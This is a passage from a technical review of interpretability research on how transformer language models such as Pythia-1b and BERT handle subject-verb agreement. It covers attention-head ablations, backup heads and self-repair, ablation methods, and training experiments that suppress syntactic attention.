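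The intact model has a gap of 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 with its average cuts the gap to 1.15:

necessity = (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67%

Patching the same head moves the gap to −1.25, and changing the subject itself moves it to −3.48:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 68%

One head out of 128 can therefore make the model prefer the wrong verb by about 3.5 to 1. The other 127 score much lower, with the next three at 14%, 6% and 4%, so Yao and colleagues have in effect used every other head as a control.

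But without that head, the model still favours the right verb by about 3 to 1 on average. Yao and colleagues report the gap after ablation but not the accuracy, so we don't know how many sentences the model would get wrong. They also don't report ablating the four leading heads together, which would show whether the weaker heads provide the rest of the preference.

They then trained a method to find the direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that carries grammatical number. Replacing only the value along that direction with its average gave a necessity of 71%, slightly higher than replacing the whole output. Replacing the other 255 dimensions didn't weaken agreement at all.

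### Eighteen neurons and a head

Yao and colleagues then built a circuit around the head by adding 18 feed-forward neurons. Ten of them operate at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words, so the model seems to mark plurals and treat singular as the default. The head carries this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Three of them push the model towards the right form and five push it away, and replacing the outputs of those five with averages widens the agreement gap by 25%.

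The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Adding the 18 neurons to the head raises necessity by only 11 points. Yao and colleagues used some manual judgement to select the circuit and don't present it as the complete mechanism. They found it using sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other types, including 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Sentence type | Example before the verb | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
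|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also works with 13 new subjects and 36 new pairs of verb forms. Opening the sentence with "Apparently" or "At the office" moves the subject to a later position, but sufficiency stays between 81% and 85%. The circuit therefore doesn't rely on attending to a fixed position in the sentence, as the low-layer heads in GPT-2 do.

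When an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency drops to 42%, and patching it no longer makes the model prefer the other verb. The model itself handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, so it must use other components too. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the verb work mainly after nouns. The head may still carry the number to "often", where different neurons then use it, but the researchers leave testing this to later work.

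### Does the head follow a dependency link?

It is hard to say whether the leading head in Pythia-1b is a syntactic head. Yao and colleagues' closest test patches one connection at a time, for example only the information the head moves from the subject to the last word before the verb. At the end of training, the connection from the subject scores 0.38 and the one from the preposition 0.18. The determiners and the noun nearest the verb contribute almost nothing.

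The paper describes these numbers as fractions of the head's sufficiency, but they look like plain sufficiency scores. For example, the paper says a weaker head in layer 15 reads almost entirely from the subject, and that head's subject connection scores 0.039, the same as the whole head's 3.9%. If the numbers are plain scores, a little over half of the leading head's effect comes from the subject and about a quarter from the preposition.

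The preposition has no grammatical number of its own, so an earlier head must have copied the subject's number there. Some of the information about number therefore reaches the verb by way of the preposition. The search would have missed the head that did the copying, because it tested heads only at the last word before the verb.

The sentences with a prepositional phrase are also a poor test of whether the head follows dependencies, because a dependency connects "doctors" to "guard", just as one connects "cabinet" to "keys". Relative clauses are a better test because in "The guard that liked the doctor", "doctor" is the object of "liked" and no dependency connects it to "guard". The circuit still has its highest scores on these sentences. This suggests that the head finds the subject of the coming verb whether or not a dependency connects it to the current word. The evidence is indirect,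 because these scores are for the whole circuit and the test of single connections used only prepositional phrases.

The head might also attend from verbs to their subjects once the verb has appeared, which would make it a syntactic head in the usual sense. Yao and colleagues didn't measure this or compare the head's attention weights with a positional baseline. Sharma and colleagues blocked a direct link from a verb marker to its subject, but only in models with one head per layer.

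### The leading heads change during training

Yao and colleagues also followed agreement through training in Pythia-1b and in ten runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, each with a different random starting point. Up to step 512, all the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the Pythia-410m runs got a median of 97% of sentence pairs right, and Pythia-1b got 99%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen slightly to 92% and 95%.

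Accuracy changed little after step 2,000, but the heads responsible for it changed. The table shows the three main heads in Pythia-1b, each with the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
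| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The head that the finished model relies on most had almost no influence when the model learned agreement, so ablating it at the end of training shows little about what the model needed in order to learn. Testing the model at step 5,000 would have identified head 7 of layer 15 as the most important, but that head hardly matters by the end of training.

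None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. That may exaggerate the turnover, because the third-ranked head often does little. In Pythia-1b it scores only 6% at the end, so a small change could put another head in its place. The top head was the same at both points in four of the ten smaller models. Of the other six, three had a new top head in an earlier layer, two in a later layer, and one in the same layer.

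The finished models also differ in how much they depend on their leading head. Its score ranges from 32% to 88% across the ten runs and exceeds 50% in seven of them. All ten models have the same design, so design alone doesn't determine where the leading head is or how much the model depends on it.

The neurons changed less than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons at the subject by their estimated influence, then counted how many of the top ones were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b the number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end. Most of the neurons that mattered later were already in the larger early set, and all 21 that mattered at step 18,000 had also mattered at step 8,000. As the leading head changed, many of these neurons began to act through the new head. The model seems to keep marking plural subjects in the same way while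 it changes how it carries that information to the verb.

Yao and colleagues don't explain why the heads change, but they suggest that the early circuit forms partly by chance from features that happen to be useful, and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. If so, the early heads might be necessary for learning even though the finished model can do without them. Testing this would require suppressing the early heads during training.

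### Filler-gap heads in the same model

Kumon and Yanaka's three filler-gap heads, which improved some agreement scores when amplified, also come from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Two are in layer 7 and one is in layer 9. If both papers number heads the same way, one of the layer 7 heads (head 6) also ranks third among Yao and colleagues' agreement heads at the end of training, with a score of 6%.

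This overlap may partly explain why amplifying the filler-gap heads also helped with agreement across a distracting noun. But the contribution would be small, and the head that matters most for agreement is not among the three. So the model doesn't seem to have a single set of heads for all grammar, although some heads may serve several constructions.

Kumon and Yanaka describe a similar path for filler-gap dependencies. Early feed-forward layers process a word such as "who", heads in the middle layers carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward layers use it to predict the next word. The pattern was different in sentences that test knowledge of capital cities, even though the related words were a similar distance apart, so the heads don't simply retrieve any useful earlier word. The same three heads stood out in 20 natural sentences from a treebank.

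Those sentences came from the treebank, but Kumon and Yanaka didn't use its dependency links to score the heads. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so a head that connects the two matches an object link. In "It was the man that the boss scared", the standard annotation treats "scared" as part of a clause that modifies "man". The same heads matter in both constructions, so they may track something broader than any single label. Testing each relation separately could therefore underestimate them.

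Other grammatical phenomena don't show this kind of sharing. Kumon and Yanaka also studied words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative word, a question or something similar to allow them ("No student has ever left"). The important heads varied with what allowed the word, such as "no", "if" or a superlative. Kumon and Yanaka suggest this is because the rule depends on meaning as well as structure.

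Filler-gap dependencies also developed differently during training. The influence of the relevant components rose steadily, and Kumon and Yanaka report no shift like the change of leading head found for agreement. They may have missed a temporary change, because they tested only one checkpoint between step 4,000 and the end. More frequent constructions developed faster. Embedded questions, as in the example with "who", had nearly reached their final scores by step 4,000, while pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is", were still below theirs at step 10,000. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in the English treebank they cite.

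### Agreement heads in 29 languages

English verbs show little agreement, so an English model might be a poor guide to how transformers handle agreement in general. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) looked for agreement heads in 29 languages and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The prompts have the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language, and the model has to supply the right verb form.

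They ran the model on two prompts that differ only in the pronoun, then patched one head at a time from the first run into the second. With D for the difference between the scores of the two competing verb endings, a head's recovery is

recovery = (D after patching − D in the second run) / (D in the first run − D in the second run)

A recovery of 1 means the head alone restores the preference from the first run. This measure is similar to Yao and colleagues' sufficiency score and doesn't test necessity.

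Gidi and colleagues compared pairs of languages by correlating the sizes of these effects across all the heads of one model. The average correlation was 0.59 among languages whose verbs agree with their subjects. Some correlation is likely in any case, since certain heads may affect almost any prediction. The study included Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish as controls because their present-tense verbs don't change with the subject. On a second measure, which also works for the controls, languages with agreement resembled each other much more than they resembled the controls.

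English falls in between because it marks only the third person singular. In all six models, the important heads for English were more similar to those for languages with agreement when the prompt required a form such as "speaks" than when it didn't. This is good evidence that the shared heads are involved in agreement itself.

Gidi and colleagues also measured where the heads attend, which few other causal studies of agreement have done. They took the 20 heads with the largest effects for each comparison and recorded their attention just before the last token of the verb. These heads put an average of 29% of their attention on the subject pronoun in languages with agreement, compared with 18% in the other languages.

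So important heads tend to attend to the subject, but an average of 29% isn't enough to show that they are syntactic heads. A few heads could attend almost entirely to the pronoun while many give it little or no attention. The paper doesn't report how often the pronoun gets a head's strongest attention. It also doesn't report a positional baseline, and the pronoun always comes right before the verb in these prompts, so attention to it could reflect position rather than syntax.

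When the whole verb form is one token, the position just before it is the pronoun itself, so attention to the subject is just attention to the current word. When the model splits the verb, as in Spanish "met" + "o" ("I put"), attention from "met" to the pronoun does follow a subject link. Gidi and colleagues don't separate these cases, and they caution that their results may not carry over from conjugation prompts to ordinary sentences.

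In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the important heads became more similar across languages as training continued. Together with the Pythia results, this suggests that models may often reorganise after they first learn agreement. But this similarity could increase without any change in the leading head, and Gidi and colleagues don't report which heads led at each checkpoint.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

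Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied sentence transformations in Llama-3-8B, such as turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher", but didn't test agreement. They set one attention head or feed-forward block at a time to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct next word fell. When they added up these drops, attention heads accounted for 35% of the total and feed-forward blocks for 65%.

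Several heads contributed to every transformation and none was a bottleneck, whereas in Pythia-1b one head dominates agreement. The difference may come from the task, since a transformation involves moving several words and changing some of their forms, while agreement requires the model to carry forward a single distinction. It may also come from model size, since the model tested on transformations is much larger.

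The split between 35% and 65% does not measure how much the model could do without attention. In Pythia-1b, feed-forward neurons mark the plural at the subject, a head carries it forward, and other feed-forward neurons use it to choose the verb. If these three steps formed a strict chain with one component each, removing any component would destroy agreement completely, so each removal would cause the same loss. Adding up the losses would assign 67% to feed-forward layers and 33% to attention, although the model would need both.

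Ablating heads one at a time can also make attention look less important than it is, because removing a head may have no effect if another head does the same job. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in every layer but only one feed-forward block, so removing a feed-forward block takes away far more of the layer than removing a head does. Chen, Miller and colleagues don't report where the contributing heads attend or compare them with dependency links, so their 35% may include syntactic heads, positional heads and heads with no recognisable role.

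## How can removing a head give the wrong answer?

Removing a head from a trained model can lead an experimenter to the wrong conclusion even if they measure agreement correctly. An important head may seem unnecessary because another head takes over its function. A head that does nothing useful may also seem necessary, because other parts of the model have adapted to its presence.

Two hypothetical models illustrate how removing a head can give the wrong answer. Each model's margin is the log ratio of the probability of "are" to that of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A margin of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and both models have a margin of 3 before any head is removed.

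In one model, heads A and B each supply 3, but later neurons cap the total at 3:

margin = min(3, A + B)

Removing either head changes nothing, and removing both leaves the model guessing.

In the other model, an old head adds 4, a later head cancels this by subtracting 4, and the rest of the model supplies 3:

margin = 4 − 4 + 3

Removing only the old head gives −1, so the model prefers "is". Removing the canceller as well brings the margin back to 3.

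| Removed | Margin with heads A and B | Margin with old head and canceller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| A, or the old head | 3 | −1 |
| B, or the canceller | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Agreement needs at least one of A and B, and it would still work if the old head and its canceller were both removed. Removing one head at a time would wrongly suggest that agreement needs the old head but neither A nor B.

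The old head illustrates what Chen and colleagues call a vestigial structure, like the human tailbone. Such a structure may form early in training and lose its use, yet stay so entangled with parts that produce and cancel information that the model can't easily recover when it is removed. They raise this possibility as a reason for doubt but don't identify an actual case.

### Backup heads and self-repair

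Removing a head can make it seem less important than it is. This is well documented, though mostly for abilities other than grammar. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary". Three heads, which they call name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then found eight backup heads that had taken over the copying.

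Removing a whole group of heads can therefore mislead too, if the group is incomplete. The label "backup" also depends on the test sentences, because on more varied text some of the backup heads copy names even when the name movers are intact.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport a named player plays. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the predicted word's lost score. Removing a layer that directly added 2 to that score would therefore lower it by only about 0.6.

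Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most probable word but did so less after the removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. One of their models was Pythia-1b, the model with the dominant agreement head. They define

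self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. On ordinary text, the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct word's score.

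Some of this repair involves no other head. Before the model scores the possible next words, it divides the running vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the size before removal and S′ the size after it, then for a head in the last layer with no other component after it

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · old score + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

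If S/S′ is 1.02, the old score is 15 and the head contributed 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

Rescaling should matter less for agreement tests, which compare the scores of two verbs. The same 2% increase adds only 0.06 to a margin of 3, and multiplying both scores by the same positive number can't change which verb scores higher. Compensation by other heads or neurons can.

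None of these three studies tested agreement. The closest evidence comes from the small agreement models of Sharma and colleagues. One of these models failed only when they blocked attention to the subject in both layers. Self-repair also may not be universal. Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of it for heads that attend to the previous token, although they call this observation anecdotal.

### Do models keep parts that cancel each other?

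A head can falsely appear important only if the model writes information and then cancels it. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small that do something like this. They attend to the correct name but lower its score, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found more broadly that the outputs of neighbouring layers tend to point in partly opposite directions in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. They compared the outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2. Random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama's would nearly always score within 0.05 of zero.

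In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger despite weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights. So training doesn't necessarily remove parts that work against each other.

This is only indirect evidence for vestigial heads. Feed-forward layers did most of the cancelling, while the outputs of attention layers tended to reinforce one another. GPT-2 didn't show the pattern, and Pythia was not among the seven families.

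The cancelling layers also responded to what came before them. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often pushed in the missing direction instead. Such a response makes false importance less likely. In the invented model, suppose the canceller follows a fraction k of any change in the old head's output. After removal of the old head,

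margin = 3 − 4(1 − k)

If k is 0, the canceller continues as before and the margin falls to −1. If k is 1, the cancellation stops without the old head and the margin stays at 3. A vestigial head can therefore look essential only if its canceller keeps working after the head is removed, for instance because both heads read the subject's number from the same earlier neurons.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) claims that compensation in general is a fixed coefficient of this kind, already present in the intact model. On this view, different ablations produce different amounts of compensation because they change a component's output by different amounts, not because the model detects damage and repairs it.

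Necessity and sufficiency scores can't distinguish a vestigial head from a useful one. Suppose the old head adds 2 to the margin for the right verb, its canceller subtracts 2 and the rest of the model adds 3, for a total of 3. The old head's output averages 0 over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. Replacing its output with that average lowers the margin to 1, a necessity of 67%. Patching in its output for a subject of the opposite number lowers the margin to −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, which is 4 of the 6 points needed to reverse it fully to −3, so sufficiency is also 67%. A head that supplied two-thirds of the margin without being cancelled would get the same scores.

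The leading agreement head in Pythia-1b has almost exactly these scores. The two scores alone can't rule out that the head is vestigial, but this is unlikely because its influence was still growing late in training.

### What should replace the head's output?

Zero ablation and mean ablation can rank the same heads in opposite orders. Suppose head P adds 5 to the margin for "are" whether the subject is singular or plural, and later parts of the model subtract 5 to compensate. Head Q adds 2 after a plural subject and subtracts 2 after a singular one. After "The keys to the cabinet", the margin is 5 + 2 − 5 = 2.

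Setting P's output to zero gives a margin of −3, so the model chooses "is". Replacing P's output with its average changes nothing, because P always writes the same value. For Q, both methods give a margin of 0 if the test set has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. Zero ablation therefore ranks P as more important than Q, although only Q carries information about number. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant.

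Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. For Q, this leaves the margin at 2 when the other input's subject is also plural and changes it to −2 when that subject is singular. The average margin is 0, but results for single sentences are very different.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from replacing a head's output into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the head provided, and it is the only part that measures the head's contribution. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, such as a singular signal after a plural subject or a value that conflicts with the rest of the model.

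Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the output of a component A with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, A = a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the normal prediction for input x, M(x, A = a) is the prediction with A fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input must do at least as much damage on average as the best constant. This is because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

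They compared the methods by ablating attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. As a reference they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The middle column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the damage under optimal ablation divided by the damage under each method, for the median component.

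| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal damage ÷ this method's damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation about three times as much. Most of the damage from zero and mean ablation therefore came from the replacement value, not from losing the component's information. The methods' rankings of components are also far from identical, so the choice of replacement value can change which components seem most important.

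This comparison covers one task in one small model, and the counterfactual reference isn't a ground truth for importance. Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses for studying agreement. If most test sentences have singular subjects, the best constant will probably signal "singular", and the head may look unimportant because the constant is usually right. A better constant also wouldn't help the model with the old head, because the canceller would still be there. With balanced sentences, the best constant in that example is 0, and the margin still falls to −1.

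### Internal states that no sentence produces

Ablation can also put a model into a state that no input would produce. Chen and colleagues warn that a network may then fail because it is brittle, even if it doesn't rely on the missing feature. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing the output of one head in a small Pythia model sometimes raised the correct word's score, although the head had been adding to that score. Only the rescaling of the running vector could have caused this, since no attention or feed-forward layer came after the head.

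Chen and colleagues cite *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) for their warning about brittleness. That study offers an alternative to removal, which is to change a model's vectors from one valid reading of a sentence to another, but it doesn't test brittleness.

In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank can be "was" if only the dog was falling, or "were" if the boy was falling too. Tucker and colleagues trained probes to read the distances between words in a syntax tree from BERT's vectors. They then adjusted the vectors until the probe's output matched the structure they wanted. With their most complex probe, adjusting the vectors toward the structure that calls for "were" made plural verbs more likely across many of the middle layers. Adjustments based on a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect.

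This is evidence that BERT uses syntactic information when it chooses a verb. The method avoids deleting syntax altogether, and both readings could occur in ordinary text. But even when the reading is valid, adjusting the vectors step by step can still produce combinations of values that no sentence would.

The same procedure had little effect on a question-answering version of BERT, which Tucker and colleagues thought might not use syntax. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) suggests that such a null result can be misleading because the adjustment may miss the copy of the syntactic information that the model uses, as in Jiang's example of a value stored twice. The paper proposes hiding random parts of the vectors from the probe while it trains, which encourages the probe to use every copy.

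### Heads that lose their importance

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) shows that the result of an ablation can depend on how far the model has been trained. The paper examines how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The study is about meaning, but the heads it examines link a noun to its adjective, which is a syntactic dependency.

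Rivière and Trott scored each model by comparing its vectors for "lamb" in pairs of sentences and checking how well the distances between them predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The score is R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain. At the end of training, the score was 0.15 for Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, and 0.52 for Pythia-410M, which has 384.

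In the larger model, they picked six heads that attended strongly to the clue to the word's meaning. They favoured heads that still did so when other words separated the clue from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", or when the clue was a verb. For each of the six, they chose a control head from the same layer. They disabled heads by setting the query and key matrices to zero, which stops a head from weighting words by their content but still lets it pass on information.

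In Pythia-410M, disabling the target heads did slightly more harm than disabling the controls, mainly to the vectors in the first half of the network. The average difference in R² was about 0.001. By the end of training, the effect of disabling the target heads had shrunk to match that of disabling the controls.

Specialised heads don't always become dispensable. In Pythia-14M, the two target heads were both in layer 3, and disabling them harmed that layer's vectors throughout training. One mattered more early on and the other later, a change that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

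The effect of disabling heads may have faded in the larger model because other heads took over, or because the six heads had compensated for one another all along. Rivière and Trott describe the experiment as disabling individual heads, which can't distinguish between these possibilities. The six heads may also never have been essential, since the effect was tiny even at its peak. Their attention patterns were more robust than those in Pythia-14M, so a clear, stable pattern was a poor predictor of how much disabling the heads would impair the model.

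### Which checks reduce which errors?

Removing heads together is the main way to avoid missing a head's importance. Pythia-1b has 128 heads, so testing every pair is feasible at 8,128 removals, but testing every set of three would take 341,376, and searching all larger sets soon becomes impossible. Even a careful search can miss relevant components. Wang and colleagues built a circuit of 26 heads that kept 87% of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name, but removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the full model had relevant components that the circuit lacked.

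*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by removing the known heads first and then testing the others again. It ranks each head by how much its importance grows:

growth = effect of removing the head after the known heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the invented model with A and B, removing B has no effect while A is present but lowers performance by 3 once A is gone, so B's growth is 3. On the Mary-and-John task, ranking heads by growth identified the backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

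This search wouldn't find the old head's canceller. Removing the canceller adds 4 to the margin whether or not the old head is present, so its growth is zero. But an ordinary scan of single heads would find the canceller, because agreement improves when it is removed. An experimenter who finds both a vital head and a component that opposes the right verb should remove them together before calling the head necessary.

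Matched random controls help identify heads that seem important only because removing them causes general disruption, but they can't identify a vestigial head. In the invented model, removing an unrelated head would do nothing and removing the old head would reverse the model's preference, so the comparison would seem to confirm that the old head is essential.

Replacing a head's output with a natural value reduces spoofing, especially the kind caused by extreme or inconsistent values. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with the same template but random names, which removed the information about names and kept the grammar constant. A test of agreement could similarly average over singular and plural versions of the same sentence. But the average of two natural outputs may be a value that no sentence produces, so a result is more convincing if it holds under several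 kinds of replacement.

Testing several training runs helps avoid mistaking a result specific to one model for a general rule. Rivière and Trott examined nine more runs of Pythia-14M. The head that attended most strongly to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of them and layer 4 in the rest, although performance developed similarly. They didn't repeat the ablations on these runs, so it is unclear whether the heads were equally important in all of them.

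All of these tests apply to existing weights, so they cannot establish whether a model needed a head to learn agreement. Repeating them throughout training would show which head the model relied on at each point, but not what it would have learned if that head had never formed.

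## Does a model learn grammar if such heads are suppressed during training?

BERT learns less grammar when a penalty discourages attention between syntactically linked words during training, but it still learns some. Chen and colleagues found this in the main experiment on whether models need such heads to learn grammar. They conclude that grammatical abilities depend on syntactic attention structure (SAS), the presence in one model of heads that specialise in different dependency relations. Their results support a more limited conclusion, partly because the penalty affects more than specialised heads.

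### The order of events in normal training

Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times from different random starting points, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each training step used 256 passages of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps cover about 13 billion tokens. The paper gives 13 million, apparently in error. They planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because longer runs often became unstable.

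In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began its own steep rise a little later, while the loss was still falling. The paper calls the jump in UAS the structure onset and the rise in BLiMP accuracy the capabilities onset. Both are defined as the point where a curve f bends upward most sharply:

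onset = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose UAS is 0.10 at 15,000 steps, 0.12 at 20,000 and 0.35 at 25,000. With Δ = 5,000, the expression at 20,000 steps is 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21. The formula gives such a point for any curve, even a smooth one, so we can use it to date a sudden change but not to prove that there was one.

The jumps don't seem to come from all-or-nothing scoring. They remained when Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the average attention weight on syntactic neighbours, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence. Five of the public MultiBERTs have checkpoints saved during training. These are consistent with the same account, but they are too far apart to show whether UAS or BLiMP accuracy rose first.

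If grammar improves after the heads form, it may depend on them, but the order alone doesn't establish this. Accuracy on most GLUE tasks also jumped at the structure onset, so the model was learning many things at once. On some BLiMP phenomena, accuracy fell at the structure onset before it rose. Several measures of the model's complexity, which fell for most of training, increased between the two onsets. The model may therefore have learned something else in that interval that grammar also requires.

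The amount of training text might also account for both the heads and the grammar. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a small BERT with four layers of eight heads on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 passages. Syntactic heads appeared abruptly, as the loss on new text dropped, but only when the set was large enough. With little text, the models overfitted before such heads could form. Scores for four common relations, including determiners and subjects, rose at about the same dataset size.

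Catteau and colleagues didn't measure grammatical ability, so their experiment confirms only the link between the heads and the loss. They also analysed a simplified mathematical model of attention. Under some conditions, its heads diverged only because they fitted chance patterns in the training data, so heads with different attention patterns are not always useful. To find out whether grammar needs syntactic heads, researchers need to change the heads while keeping the training text the same.

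### A penalty on attention between linked words

Chen and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training loss:

L = gap-filling loss + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of words that a dependency link connects. The score γ is

γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from word i to word j, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. An automatic parser, spaCy, supplied the links, so some of them will have been wrong.

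In the invented row from the first section, the weight from "are" to "keys" is 0.71. If the weight from "keys" to "are" is 0.10 and no other head has larger weights for this pair, γ is 0.81. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for suppression. The penalty adds up over links, and a passage of 512 tokens may contain around 400 of them. If γ averaged 1, the penalty would be 0.001 × 400 = 0.4. The normal model's loss after 100,000 steps is 1.77, so a penalty of this size would be large enough to influence training.

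The penalty uses the maximum, so only the head with the largest weight counts for each direction of a link. If twelve heads each attend from "are" to "keys" with a weight of 0.06, their weights add up to 0.72, slightly more than the single head's 0.71. But the penalty for this direction falls from 0.71 to 0.06. The penalty therefore discourages concentrated attention far more than scattered attention, which suits an experiment on specialised heads. Scattered attention is probably harder for the model to use, though, since each of the twelve heads would give 94% of its attention to other words.

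The penalty had the intended effect on the attention weights, keeping UAS low. The suppressed model showed no clear structure onset or capabilities onset.

### How much grammar did the suppressed model learn?

Chen and colleagues compared normal training with training that suppressed these heads throughout, promoted them throughout, or suppressed them for only the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. Lower loss is better, and guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP.

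| Training | Loss, 100K steps | BLiMP, 100K | GLUE, 100K | Loss, 300K steps | BLiMP, 300K | GLUE, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed for 3K steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

After 100,000 steps, the suppressed model was still well above guessing. The share of the normal model's margin over chance that it kept is

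(0.67 − 0.50) / (0.74 − 0.50) = 0.17 / 0.24 = 71%

This result shows that BERT can learn some grammar without syntactic heads, provided that the penalty really removed them. It also supports the claim that these heads are necessary for normal grammatical ability, at least for this length of training.

After 300,000 steps, the share had fallen to 0.12/0.25, or 48%. By then the suppressed model had improved on the loss and on GLUE, but not on BLiMP. Its BLiMP score fell from 0.67 to 0.62, which could be chance, since the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.05. The gap between the normal and suppressed models is also uncertain. It is just under two standard errors at both points, going by the rounded figures, although Chen and colleagues report the gap at 100,000 steps as significant in a one-sided test.

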